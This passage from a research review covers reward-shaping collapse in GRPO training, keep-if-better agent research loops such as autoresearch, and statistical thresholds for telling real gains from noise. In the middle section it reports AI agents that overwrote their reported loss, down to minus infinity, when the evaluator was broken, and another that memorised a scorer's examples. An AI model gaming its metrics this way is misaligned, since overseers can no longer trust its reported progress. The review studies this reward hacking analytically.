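A tenfold change in λ made no clear difference, as the formula predicts. The sweep alone does not prove that the prediction reward caused the collapse, because the advantages would also be independent of λ if the penalty for invalid actions dominated. But the runs without the prediction reward had the same penalty and division, and none of them collapsed.

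Some of the registered predictions failed. Wang expected the weakest model to collapse first and the strongest last, but success reached zero at step 30 for the smallest model, step 65 for the largest and step 85 for the middle one.

### Why a cap on the total gave no protection

The intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so an episode's prediction rewards add up to λ(Φ_T − Φ₀), where Φ₀ and Φ_T are the first and last accuracies. This total is at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for completing the task.

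The guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply here. Φ measures the agent's own predictions, so its value in a given situation changes as the agent learns.

The limit on the total reward also does not limit the advantages, because the software normalises the rewards for individual steps instead of the total. It treats each step as a separate training sample, pools all the steps from a group's four episodes (up to 200) and divides each step's reward by the standard deviation of the pool. Suppose an agent's accuracy alternates between 0.5 and 1. Its step rewards alternate between +0.05 and −0.05 and almost cancel over the episode, but their standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training then strongly encourages whatever the agent wrote on the steps where accuracy rose, while the negative reward for the later fall in accuracy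 goes to a different step.

The advantages Wang measured, 5 to 9, support this account because they are too large for a pool of four values, where every value lies less than 2 standard deviations from the mean. In a pool of 200, a value can lie about 14 standard deviations away.

Normalising episode totals would not have solved the problem, because the division would still magnify small differences between the totals of failed episodes. Capping the reward limits its share of the score, but the division removes that limit whenever the rest of the score is constant.

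### Isolating the division

To find the cause, Wang removed or replaced one part of the 4-billion-parameter setup at a time.

| Training setup | Final success |
|---|---|
| Prediction reward and division by σ | 1.0% |
| No prediction reward | 49.5% |
| No division | 51.6% |
| Neither | 52.6% |
| Both, but without the all-fail groups | 39.6% |
| Division, with random rewards of the same variance | 23.4% |

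Removing only the division restored performance to the baseline. The prediction reward still didn't help, since the run with neither feature did about as well. It scored 57.9% in the 140-game test, compared with 52.9% for the run with only the division removed.

Leaving out the all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, but success stayed about 10 points below the baseline. This filter discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step. The random rewards greatly reduced success but did not drive it to zero permanently, which suggests that a full collapse requires a reward that the agent can learn to raise.

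Results with other training algorithms suggest the same cause. PPO and two other methods that do not divide by a group's standard deviation completed training with the prediction reward without collapsing. One of them divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. A method that kept the division within groups collapsed.

A collapse in success doesn't strictly require all-fail groups either. WebShop, a simulated online shop, gives partial scores between 0 and 1, so the attempts in a group rarely all earn the same score. In WebShop's easier version, the prediction reward still cut success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division raised it to 59.4%. Wang attributes the collapse to the prediction rewards varying more than the task scores.

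Removing the division after a collapse did not help in the one run Wang tried. He resumed the collapsed run without it for 50 steps, and all 11 tests found no successes. By then the agent predicted perfectly and always failed, so neither reward distinguished one attempt from another. Slowly reducing λ to zero also came too late, because the decline had begun by the time λ reached 0.068. A faster reduction, completed while the agent was still improving, avoided the collapse and ended at 40.1%.

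Most of these variants were run only once, and all the comparisons use Qwen3 models. The difference between 1% and 50% is far too large to be noise, but small differences between the healthy runs mean little.

### When the shortest wrong answer wins

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found a similar collapse with a much more ordinary shaping reward, a penalty for long answers. The reward was

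r = outcome − λ × min(length/512, 1),

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and length is the number of characters. Yu based the design on a search agent whose answers had shrunk from about 24 characters to about 7 under a hand-tuned reward.

Suppose λ is 0.3 and a model gives three wrong answers of 50, 200 and 400 characters. Their rewards are −0.03, −0.12 and −0.23, and GRPO turns these into advantages of about 1.16, 0.12 and −1.28. The update strongly encourages the 50-character answer even though it is just as wrong as the others. Yu calls such values phantom advantages because they look like evidence about the task but reflect only the shaping reward.

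Some training software already discards groups whose answers all pass or all fail. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does this and then draws more prompts to refill the batch. In verl, an open-source library, the user chooses which number the filter checks. Checking the true outcome removes all-fail groups, but checking the total score keeps a group in if its wrong answers differ in length, because they get different scores.

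Yu compared the choices by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 40 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The model began with an accuracy of about 0.715. The λ = 0.3 column gives the average of four runs, and the other columns give single runs.

| Groups that the filter removes | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.055 | 0.080 | 0.000 |
| Groups with equal shaped scores | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.021 |
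| Groups with equal true outcomes | 0.764 | 0.754 | 0.736 |

Filtering on the shaped score was about as bad as not filtering. While training was still healthy, it removed about 2 of the 32 groups in each batch, whereas the filter on true outcomes removed 16 to 24. In the collapsed runs, the final answers were about 3 to 18 tokens long at λ = 0.3, and the unfiltered model's answers averaged one token at λ = 0.5.

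A larger λ sped up the collapse. This is consistent with the cancellation, because λ still matters in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Yu does not rule out that some much smaller λ would be safe over 40 steps.

### One setting in the official trainer

In those runs, Yu set the advantages of the removed groups to zero instead of replacing the groups. Another comparison used verl's official DAPO trainer, which does replace removed groups, and changed only the number that the filter checks.

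| Filter checks | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Steps that needed more prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped score | 0.716 | 0.160 | 0 of 40 |
| True outcome | 0.714 | 0.763 | 29 of 40 |

The trainer gave no error or warning in the first case. The filter was running, but it removed so few groups that the trainer never needed more prompts. The published DAPO recipe filters on accuracy, so the failure comes from using a documented option with a shaped reward, not from the recipe itself. Filtering on outcomes required the trainer to generate 69 batches of answers instead of 40.

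The outcome filter can work with an imperfect checker. Estimated accuracy still ended at 0.745 when Yu deliberately reversed 5% of the verdicts, and at 0.756 when he reversed 15%. False verdicts make some all-fail groups look mixed, so the filter misses them. At 15%, it removed fewer than a third of the groups, but that was enough in these single runs.

The danger depended more on how hard the task was for the model than on the model's size. A 7-billion-parameter model already solved 91.3% of GSM8K, and at most one group in 32 failed completely, so Yu expected little effect there. On the harder MATH problems, the same model's accuracy fell to zero unless the filter checked the true outcome. Designers are most likely to add shaping rewards to hard tasks, which also have the most all-fail groups.

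### Dr. GRPO as a test of the cause

Yu repeated the comparison with Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by σ.

| Groups that the filter removes | GSM8K, 1.5B, GRPO | GSM8K, 1.5B, Dr. GRPO | MATH, 7B, GRPO | MATH, 7B, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | 0.718 | 0.000 | 0.675 |
| Equal shaped scores | 0.040 | 0.747 | 0.000 | 0.639 |
| Equal true outcomes | 0.754 | 0.738 | 0.647 | 0.665 |

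Without the division, the model kept its accuracy on GSM8K and improved on MATH, even with no filter. Yu explains this with arithmetic. In an all-fail group whose rewards run from −0.30 to −0.05, the advantages reach about ±1.4 with the division and ±0.12 without it. A mixed group still reaches about ±0.7 without it, so the real successes influence training much more than the differences in length do.

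Every Dr. GRPO figure comes from one run of 40 steps. This is a fairly easy test, because dropping the division helps most when batches contain many groups with real differences, as these still did. GSPO, another GRPO variant, changes a different part of the update and keeps the division. Without the outcome filter, it collapsed to an accuracy of 0.030 or lower.

### Shortcuts that leave the answer intact

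Magnification does not always cause a collapse. When Yu reversed the length term so that the longest wrong answer scored best, accuracy after 40 steps was between 0.736 and 0.754 with every filter. In another test, wrong answers lost reward if they lacked the expected answer marker, and accuracy ended between 0.736 and 0.769.

Yu suggests this is because shortening an answer eventually deletes the reasoning and the result, while padding or formatting leaves them in place. A model that pads its wrong answers can still solve the next problem and earn the full reward of 1, but a model that writes only one token cannot. The prediction reward in Wang's study fits this pattern, since an agent that repeats one action to stay predictable cannot carry an object across a house.

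These tests are too small to show that rewards for length or format are safe. Each result comes from one run, and a model might take longer than 40 steps to learn a harmful way of padding. Accuracy also does not measure the money and reading time that users spend on unnecessarily long answers.

Wang's and Yu's evidence comes almost entirely from Qwen models, and Yu trained only small add-on weights. Li and colleagues used a Llama model in the film recommender training run that diverged, which hints that the instability also affects other models. But the rewards in that run reflected real recommendations, so it does not test the effect of a shaping reward.

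### Length penalties outside all-fail groups

Longer experiments with length penalties confirm the danger but show that all-fail groups are only part of it. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths for 1,200 steps. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on a 500-problem test and averaged 5,553 tokens per answer. Every run in the table gave correct answers a bonus for being short, and some also made the reward for wrong answers depend on length.

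| Weight of the length term on wrong answers | Final accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Even a weight of 0.01 led to a collapse, as expected from the cancellation. But this model was trained on groups of 16 answers, and all 16 are rarely wrong. Lee and colleagues calculate that this happens only 2.8% of the time on a problem that the model solves one time in five. They therefore propose that the length term also has an effect in mixed groups, where the advantages are small but consistently favor shorter answers.

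There are two problems with their account. First, the formula printed for the three weighted runs gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, but the analysis assumes they get a lower one. If the training code followed the printed formula, the bonus for short correct answers must have caused the shortening. A simpler penalty in the same study, which subtracts 0.3 times the relative length from every answer, avoids this ambiguity. It reduced accuracy to 68.0% and answers to 561 tokens. Second, the analysis describes advantages that grow without limit as the lengths of wrong answers converge. With two answers, however, the advantages are always 1 and −1, so the pressure stays at full strength as the lengths converge but does not grow.

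The second run in the table is stronger evidence that groups of all-wrong answers aren't the only cause, because it collapsed without any length term on wrong answers. When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards again differ only by the brevity bonus, and GRPO magnifies that difference in the same way. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) identify this problem in methods that make a correct answer worth slightly less for each extra token. They left out the division that magnifies the difference, and their 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer on a maths test shrank from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. Strict length limits on two of the model's three answering modes also contributed to this result, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division.

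*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that an added length penalty reduced task performance at every strength tested. The paper's alternative, GR³, multiplies the task reward by a factor that is smaller for longer answers. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 gets 0 at any length, so a group of answers that all fail stays tied. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GR³ scored 60.1% on a 2024 competition test with 7,923 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for ordinary GRPO.

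The GR³ comparisons also suggest that exempting wrong answers from a length penalty is not enough. An earlier method that penalises length only in correct answers matched ordinary GRPO on the competition test, but on easier problems it scored 76.0% at one penalty strength and 60.5% at a higher one, compared with 87.2% for GRPO. Groups in which every answer is correct are more common on easy problems, so magnification within those groups may explain the difference. GR³ discards groups in which every answer earns the maximum reward.

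### When the magnified difference is real progress

The same magnification can help if the small reward measures something the designer wants. Hu and colleagues use it to train agents on long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a clean database from six months of messy sales records. A program creates each task from a complete correct solution, so it also has the correct result of every intermediate stage. It gives the agent's final files a progress score Φ between 0 and 1. The total reward is 0.25 × Φ, plus 1 if the agent passes.

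In one group of eight attempts, two agents submitted incomplete databases, five reached their text limit, and one built a complete database but never submitted it. Pass/fail scoring gave all eight zero. Their progress scores differed, so GRPO could reinforce the attempts that got further.

This reward is much harder to exploit than a reward for accurately predicting one's own observations. Φ compares the files with a known solution and falls if the agent destroys finished work. Before accepting a task, the researchers check that 14 attempts to cheat all receive a progress score of zero. They also add up the changes in progress over a whole attempt before normalising, so the agent earns nothing extra by undoing progress and making it again.

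A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 28% of the tasks in a test of computing and mathematical work, with five attempts at each. This was a 65% improvement over the original model. The gain came from both the new training tasks and the reward. An exact progress score does not stop GRPO from magnifying trivial differences between failed attempts.

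## Does an agent that keeps every measured improvement make progress?

An agent can accumulate trivial improvements even when it isn't being trained. In a keep-if-better loop, the agent tries a change, measures the score and keeps the change if the score improved, however slightly. Each change it keeps sets the score that the next one must beat.

The best-known example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes and checks the validation loss, a measure in bits per byte of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If an edit lowers the loss, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else.

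Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained about 11% faster. According to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, the time to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. A lucky score on the small model would not speed up the larger one, so the 20 changes almost certainly include real improvements. But he tested them on the larger model only as a set, so some may do nothing.

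A smaller run kept at least one change with no lasting value. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reports that the run's progress chart shows 83 experiments and 15 kept changes. In a Hacker News thread started by the user simonpure, a commenter pointed out that the last kept change was "random seed 42 -> 137". The seed fixes a run's arbitrary choices, such as the model's starting weights. The new seed may well have produced a slightly better model that time, but researchers learn nothing from it about how to train the next one.

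Karpathy had instructed the agent that a tiny gain is not worth ugly complexity. This is a sensible rule for code that people have to read, and it discourages some trivial improvements. It doesn't apply to the seed change, because replacing one number with another adds no complexity.

### What chance alone yields

Suppose an agent makes 80 runs and none of its changes has any effect. Each score is then the same true value plus random noise. The first run counts as the best so far, the second beats it half the time, and run k sets a new best with probability 1/k, because each of the k runs is equally likely to have the lowest loss. The expected number of bests is

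1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/80 ≈ 5.

One of these is the starting point, so the agent keeps about four useless changes. Less measurement noise would make the apparent gains smaller but no less frequent.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, the lowest of 80 scores will on average be roughly 0.05 (about 2.4 standard deviations) below the true value. A chart of the best score would fall quickly at first and then in smaller, less frequent steps, much like the curve produced by real research with diminishing returns.

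Luck alone would produce about four kept changes, so it poorly explains the fifteen in Karpathy's chart. But lucky changes become more frequent after a real gain. Suppose the 80 runs fall into four blocks of 20, and each block after the first opens with a real gain large enough to beat every earlier score. The improved code has only one score at that point, so the count of lucky records starts again. Each block adds about 2.6 lucky records after its first run, or about 10 in all. The chart would show about 13 kept changes, of which only three improved the code.

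### Why the lucky gains stay

The basic loop does not rerun the winning code, so a change accepted because of a lucky score stays in the code, and later experiments build on it. Even a slightly harmful change can be accepted this way.

The lucky score also becomes the score to beat. After those 80 runs, the record is about 0.05 better than the code's true performance, so a change that really lowers the loss by 0.02 still needs a lot of luck to pass. The agent could instead rerun the old code alongside each new version, but then useless changes are much more likely to be accepted. The table gives the chance of acceptance under each rule, with one run of the new code and noise of 0.02.

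| New score must beat | Useless change | Real gain of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| The best of 80 earlier scores | 1% | 10% |
| One fresh run of the old code | 50% | 76% |

Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, tried the second rule on a version of autoresearch for Apple computers. Their test change renamed a variable, which cannot affect training. The renamed code beat a fresh run of the original code 8 times in 20, but only one of its 20 runs beat the best of five earlier scores. They also cite Mengye Ren's estimate, based on 693 runs of unchanged code on another benchmark, that about one in seven useless changes would pass a one-run check even if the check required a minimum gain.

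The noise in Zanolini and Le's forty runs had a standard deviation of 0.016 bits per byte. In one of Karpathy's overnight runs, the loss fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697 over 126 experiments, an improvement of 0.028. With noise of 0.016, the best of 126 useless changes would look about 0.04 better than the original. Karpathy's noise was probably much smaller, since he used a data-centre processor, while Zanolini and Le's desktop computer completed only about 20 training steps in five minutes. Still, the curve alone can't show whether the agent made progress, and the speed-up on the larger model is better evidence.

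The problem gets worse as a run goes on. *Rehearse* (2026) examined logs from a research agent called AutoSOTA and found that in the first two iterations, 70% of its changes improved the score, compared with 43% from the sixth onwards. Among the changes that improved it, the average gain shrank from 3.6% to 0.3%. The noise in the score does not shrink as the gains do, so a late gain is more likely than an early one to be luck.

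### Agents with a working, a frozen and a random score

In the Hacker News thread, another commenter asked whether the agent was more or less making random changes, some of which happened to work. Karpathy replied that the agent could rewrite any part of the code and find a good setting faster than a standard search, though he agreed that many of its early changes only tuned existing settings.

Saponati (2026), in *research loops and self-improvement*, tested this question by having three OpenAI models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, each run a loop modelled on autoresearch ten times. Each run lasted a little over four hours, enough for about 50 experiments. For comparison, ten more runs picked a random value for a setting at every step. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark beat this random search, while GPT-5.3-Codex did worse.

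The number of accepted changes was a poor guide to the result because it didn't reflect the kinds of changes each agent tried. GPT-5.3-Codex mostly adjusted the learning rate, while the other two also tried changing the model's structure. Making the model deeper was the most effective idea, but Spark proposed it fairly rarely.

A week later, Saponati repeated the experiment with an evaluator that returned the same number whatever the agent did, so no honest change could pass. Spark, which completed only three runs because of crashes, never detected the fault. The other two models often detected it and tried to repair it, GPT-5.5 sometimes within five experiments and GPT-5.3-Codex usually after at least 20. Both eventually overwrote the reported loss with a lower figure, which the loop accepted as an improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex lowered the figure in small steps, each of which counted as another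 success. GPT-5.5 immediately set it to zero, then tried negative numbers and settled on minus infinity. It then returned to ordinary experiments, noting that nothing could improve the score.

This is tampering, since the agents changed the measurement and improved nothing. The small steps resemble the centimetre-by-centimetre records of the pole vault and fit the acceptance rule just as well, but they are weak evidence that the model was rationing its gains. Each experiment only had to beat the last reported figure. An agent that solves that problem afresh every time will produce a series of drops without planning the next one, and it may prefer small drops because they look believable. Showing that the agent planned the slices would require some sign that it was saving a larger drop for later, and Saponati does not claim this. GPT-5.5 worked under the same rule and used up every possible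 future gain at once, which an agent trying to collect as many successes as possible would avoid.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) also reports large differences between agents under one rule. In its twelve runs, agents wrote software to analyse recordings of Quran recitation, and lower scores were better. One agent kept its code general even when this made its score worse. Another reduced its score as far as it could by any available means, including memorising the examples that the scorer used. Each agent behaved consistently across its own runs, so the behaviour depends on more than the acceptance rule.

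In Saponati's third experiment, published in June without the number of runs, the evaluator returned a fixed value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 50 experiments, chance alone would produce three or four new bests after the first result and an apparent gain of about 0.045. Some agents remarked that a particular result might be noisy, but none recognised that the evaluator was broken, and none overwrote the score. When its other changes failed, GPT-5.5 changed the random seed, much as Karpathy's agent had, but this could not affect the score, which did not depend on the model.

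Agents can spot a frozen score but miss a random one, though both are equally useless. This is probably because a frozen score never improves, which gives the agent reason to look for a fault, while a random score sometimes improves by chance. The noisy evaluator is therefore more dangerous for a designer, even though it led to no cheating.

### How many accepted gains survive a second look?

No published study seems to have used fresh seeds to rerun every change a research agent accepted. Several studies in 2026 checked a loop's final results in other ways, and their findings vary a good deal.

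*MedForge-RSI* (2026), a paper on a self-improving detector of faked medical images, repeated two of its setups. The one with the best single score, 87.0, scored 76.5 and 74.5 when repeated, and its average of 79.3 was no better than that of a system that did no learning. The second setup scored 86.5 and 81.5, averaging about 4.5 points above that control, so its improvement held up, though over only two runs. Shin (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, had agents search for better ways to combine economic forecasts. The methods they found improved on the benchmarks of an earlier study. Shin also added a test on data held back from the search, to help distinguish robust improvements from ones that fit only a particular sample.

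The most detailed evidence comes from loops that improve written instructions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had a Qwen model repeatedly write four new versions of the instruction it was following. The loop kept the best version if it beat the current one on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang then scored the results on 600 questions the loop had not used. They did the same with GEPA, an existing tool that rewrites instructions after examining a model's mistakes. The table shows gains in percentage points for loops that began with an instruction that already worked well. TREC tests sorting questions by type, and Banking77 tests sorting bank customers' requests.

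| Loop and task | Reported, 16 questions | Real | Reported, 256 questions | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With 16 questions, the Qwen loops showed large measured gains but made no progress. The loop used the same 16 questions every time, so an instruction that happened to suit them would do well again on a repeat test. Unlike the noise in a training run, this kind of luck could be detected only with new questions.

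The same loops made plenty of progress from a poor start. When the Qwen model began with a one-sentence instruction, its accuracy on new TREC questions rose by 37 to 39 points, regardless of the number of test questions. Nearly all of this gain came from the first round of rewriting. Afterwards, only 7% of rewrites on TREC and 20% on Banking77 were real improvements. A keep-if-better loop therefore works well while large gains are easy to find, but it continues to report gains after the large ones run out.

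Hu and Tang also looked for the effect of an inflated record, which they call lock-in. With the 16-question set, later accepted changes overstated their gains by 5.2 points, whereas a comparison on fresh questions would predict 9.7. This is consistent with the lucky record having become harder to beat, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. Lock-in may also help explain the surprising result that the stricter acceptance rules they tried did not produce better final instructions over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher. The clearest damage in these loops was to the report of progress rather than to the instruction.

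Selection can also give an idea credit that belongs to one particular program. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) took ideas that agents had tried on 31 classification tasks and had new programs written for the same ideas. The programs originally selected for their high scores beat the new ones by about 0.4 points of accuracy. That gap is small, and in one analysis a single task accounted for nearly all of it.

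There is also evidence that some measured gains are real. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) repeated whole agent runs three more times on six scientific benchmarks, using Claude Opus 4.6. Gains from ordinary engineering, such as swapping in a stronger base model, recurred at a similar size nearly every time, while gains that depended on a new insight varied more. Repeating a whole run is slightly different from re-testing one accepted change, because the agent may reach the same score by another route. But gains that kept recurring at a similar size are unlikely to be flukes.

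Some agents recheck the changes they have kept. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that measures how much scores vary between seeds before it starts, and reruns its best candidates on new seeds. It then undoes each accepted change separately to see whether the score gets worse. A change that only altered the seed would be very unlikely to pass these checks.

Strong models sometimes do similar checks without being told to. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models that tried to train a small language model in fewer steps. The company gave the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise, and in 62 of about 100 runs they measured the noise themselves. Those runs were concentrated near the top of the results. After adding a change, the stronger agents retested earlier changes and removed those that no longer helped. Moonshot's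 Kimi K3 deleted two parts of its previous record-setting method after a new part made them useless.

Weaker agents in the same experiment often made the opposite mistake and threw away small gains that were not convincing on their own. Claude Fable 5, which made the most progress, began testing changes in pairs when it could no longer find individual changes that helped. Some pairs improved the result even though each change alone made it worse. One late re-test of an earlier idea also saved 31 training steps.

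## How can a worthless gain be told from a small real one?

Agents can err by keeping a lucky score or by discarding a small gain that would have lasted. Avoiding both errors takes a statistical judgement about whether the gain would appear again in a fresh experiment, and a judgement about whether a gain of that size outweighs its drawbacks.

In medicine, *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* (de Vet, Terwee and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes the minimally detectable change, which is large enough to stand out from measurement error, from the minimally important change, which is large enough to matter. The paper found that some methods for setting the minimally important change had measured only the minimally detectable change.

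### Enough data makes any real gain significant

Suppose a researcher runs the old code and the new code n times each, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A significance test divides the measured gain by this error to get z. If z is above 1.645, the gain is significant at the one-sided 5% level, which a useless change would reach 5% of the time.

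For any true gain above zero, z rises with n because the error shrinks. If the true gain is 0.0001 bits per byte and σ is 0.003, z averages about 0.24 with 100 runs of each version, 2.4 with 10,000, and 24 with a million. *The ASA Statement on p values*, from the American Statistical Association, states that even a tiny effect can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough or the measurement precise enough. A rule that accepts only significant gains therefore guards against lucky results but not against trivial improvements, since an agent with a large computing budget can make almost any real gain significant by adding runs.

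The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* tests AI-written solutions to a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. It scores each solution by running it 200 times, which cuts the random error about 14-fold. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made most of their gains by shortening a padded training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. That saving would be useful to someone who pays for training time, but it would reveal little about new training methods.

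### Measuring the noise floor

To estimate σ, a researcher runs unchanged code several times and takes the standard deviation of the scores. A few runs give only a rough estimate. If the noise follows a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true σ is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate after five runs, and 0.76 to 1.46 times after 20.

The repeated runs also have to vary everything that might differ in the real comparison. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that language models' scores on maths benchmarks are highly sensitive to random seeds, text-generation settings, prompt format, and even hardware and software. If the old code runs on one machine and the new code on another, more runs on each can't separate the effect of the code from the effect of the machine.

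Researchers can reduce the noise with a paired comparison, running both versions on the same seeds. If a seed is lucky for both, much of the luck cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. The standard deviation of the difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the paired scores. A correlation of 0.9 cuts the number of runs needed by 90%.

In Prime Intellect's experiment, research agents in 42 runs discovered that repeating the same code on the same seed still changes the loss slightly, because graphics processors don't calculate in exactly the same way each time. This noise is much smaller than the noise between seeds, so several models rebuilt their tests around shared seeds. However, a test on a single shared seed shows only that the change helped on that seed, and a change that alters how the program uses random numbers may destroy the correlation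 between paired runs that the method relies on.

### How many runs a small gain needs

The number of runs needed to detect a gain of size d depends on two error rates. To keep useless changes out, the measured gain must exceed z₁ standard errors, and z₁ = 1.645 lets 5% of them through. To let real gains in, d must lie a further z₂ standard errors above that line, and z₂ = 0.842 gives a real gain an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power. So d = (z₁ + z₂) × σ√(2/n), or

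n ≈ 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/d²

runs of each version. The table uses σ = 0.003 and five-minute runs like those in autoresearch.

| Gain to detect | Runs of each version | Total time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 446 | 74 hours |
| 0.001 | 112 | 19 hours |
| 0.002 | 28 | 4.7 hours |
| 0.005 | 5 | 50 minutes |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula treats σ as known, so it slightly underestimates that number when n is as low as 5. Pairing runs with a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the 112 runs to 12.

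Using too few runs also makes small gains that reach significance look larger than they are. With five runs of each version, the measured gain must exceed 0.0031 to be significant. A true gain of 0.001 reaches significance only 13% of the time, and when it does, the measured gain is more than three times the true one. This calculation assumes a single change chosen in advance. When many useless changes are tried, the best of them often reaches significance by luck.

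### The minimal important difference

The formula needs a value for d, and statistics cannot supply one. Clinical researchers often use the minimal important difference, originally defined in 1989 as the smallest change in a score that patients perceive as beneficial and that would justify changing their treatment, if side effects and costs are not excessive.

The preferred way to set the minimal important difference uses an anchor, which is an outside judgement such as a patient's report of feeling slightly better. *Clinical Relevance of Physical Function Outcomes in Cancer Cachexia* describes more than one way to calculate the difference from an anchor. Suppose patients who feel slightly better have gained an average of 9 points on a 100-point scale, and patients who feel no different have gained an average of 2. The minimal important difference is 9 if the researcher uses the improved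 group's average gain, and 7 if the researcher subtracts the other group's average gain from it.

Distribution-based methods use only a statistic of the scores, such as half their standard deviation, without outside judgement. *Minimal important differences of EORTC QLQ-C30 for metastatic breast cancer patients* compares them with anchor-based methods on one questionnaire. For overall quality of life, anchor-based methods gave thresholds of 8 to 11 points, and distribution-based methods gave thresholds of 4.4 to 11.

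De Vet and colleagues prefer anchors because a rule based only on the spread of scores doesn't define importance. But anchors also have problems. Vach and Saxer (2024), in *Anchor-based minimal important difference values are often sensitive to the distribution*, argue that the threshold should not depend on which treatments the patients in the original study received, since doctors will later use it to compare treatments. Many anchor-based values fail that requirement. *Approaches for estimating minimal clinically important differences in systemic lupus erythematosus* adds that patients may misremember how they felt, and that the threshold can fall within the questionnaire's random variation. A review of 12 studies on urinary incontinence, *The minimal important difference of patient-reported outcome measures*, rated every anchor-based study as low in credibility.

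Health economists also object, in *Trial-based clinical and economic analyses*, that the size of a benefit means little until it is compared with the difference in cost. The 1989 definition mentioned cost and side effects, but many researchers have dropped that clause. *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments* cites a 2022 review in which 65 of the 95 articles that gave a definition left it out.

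A newer measure, the smallest worthwhile effect, takes a treatment's drawbacks into account. *Public acceptance and expectations for Lecanemab*, a study of an Alzheimer's drug, explains the method. Researchers tell people about the disease, the treatment's side effects and costs, and how many patients get worse without it. They then ask each person how effective the treatment would have to be for them to accept it.

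The smallest improvement that patients think justifies a treatment can be much larger than the smallest they notice. In *The smallest worthwhile effect on pain and function for rotator cuff repair*, 56 participants wanted shoulder surgery to improve their pain and function score by at least 28 points out of 100 more than the alternatives would. Estimates of the smallest improvement patients notice, called the minimal important difference, run from 13.5 to 28 points on the same scale. A patient might therefore notice a gain of 15 points and still not think it worth an operation.

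*The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* advises researchers to set this value before the trial and for the particular treatment, because no single value suits every use of a scale. If they cannot survey patients, a panel that includes patients can agree on a figure. Researchers can then use the value as d in the sample-size formula. *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, written for designers of clinical trials, also recommends a target that patients, doctors or other stakeholders consider realistic or important.

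### Putting a price on a faster program

The company with the program optimiser could set its minimum in much the same way. Suppose an engineer's time to review a rewrite costs $50, computing costs $2 an hour, and the program runs 12,000 times a year. Each second saved per run is worth about $6.67 a year, so a rewrite has to save 7.5 seconds per run to pay for its review within a year. A rewrite that saves 0.1 seconds is worthless. If the program runs 1.2 million times a year, the minimum falls to 0.075 seconds and the same rewrite is worth having.

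The company should set this minimum before it sees any results, because afterwards it could easily persuade itself that the gain it found is large enough. It can then compare the minimum with the whole range of gains that the data support. The next table uses a minimum worthwhile gain of 0.002.

| Measured gain | 95% interval | Real? | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0040 | 0.0030 to 0.0050 | Yes | Yes |
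| 0.0005 | 0.0002 to 0.0008 | Yes | No |
| 0.0005 | −0.0005 to 0.0015 | Unknown | No |
| 0.0030 | −0.0010 to 0.0070 | Unknown | Unknown |

The gain in the second row would pass a significance test. The company can reject the change in the third row without doing more runs to find out whether the gain is real.

### Small gains that add up

The medical model fits less well when improvements accumulate. A patient can judge an operation on its own, but a programmer can combine twenty changes that each gain 0.001. A minimum of 0.002 per change would reject them all. METR (2026) points to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Its 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, an average reduction of about 4.4% per record.

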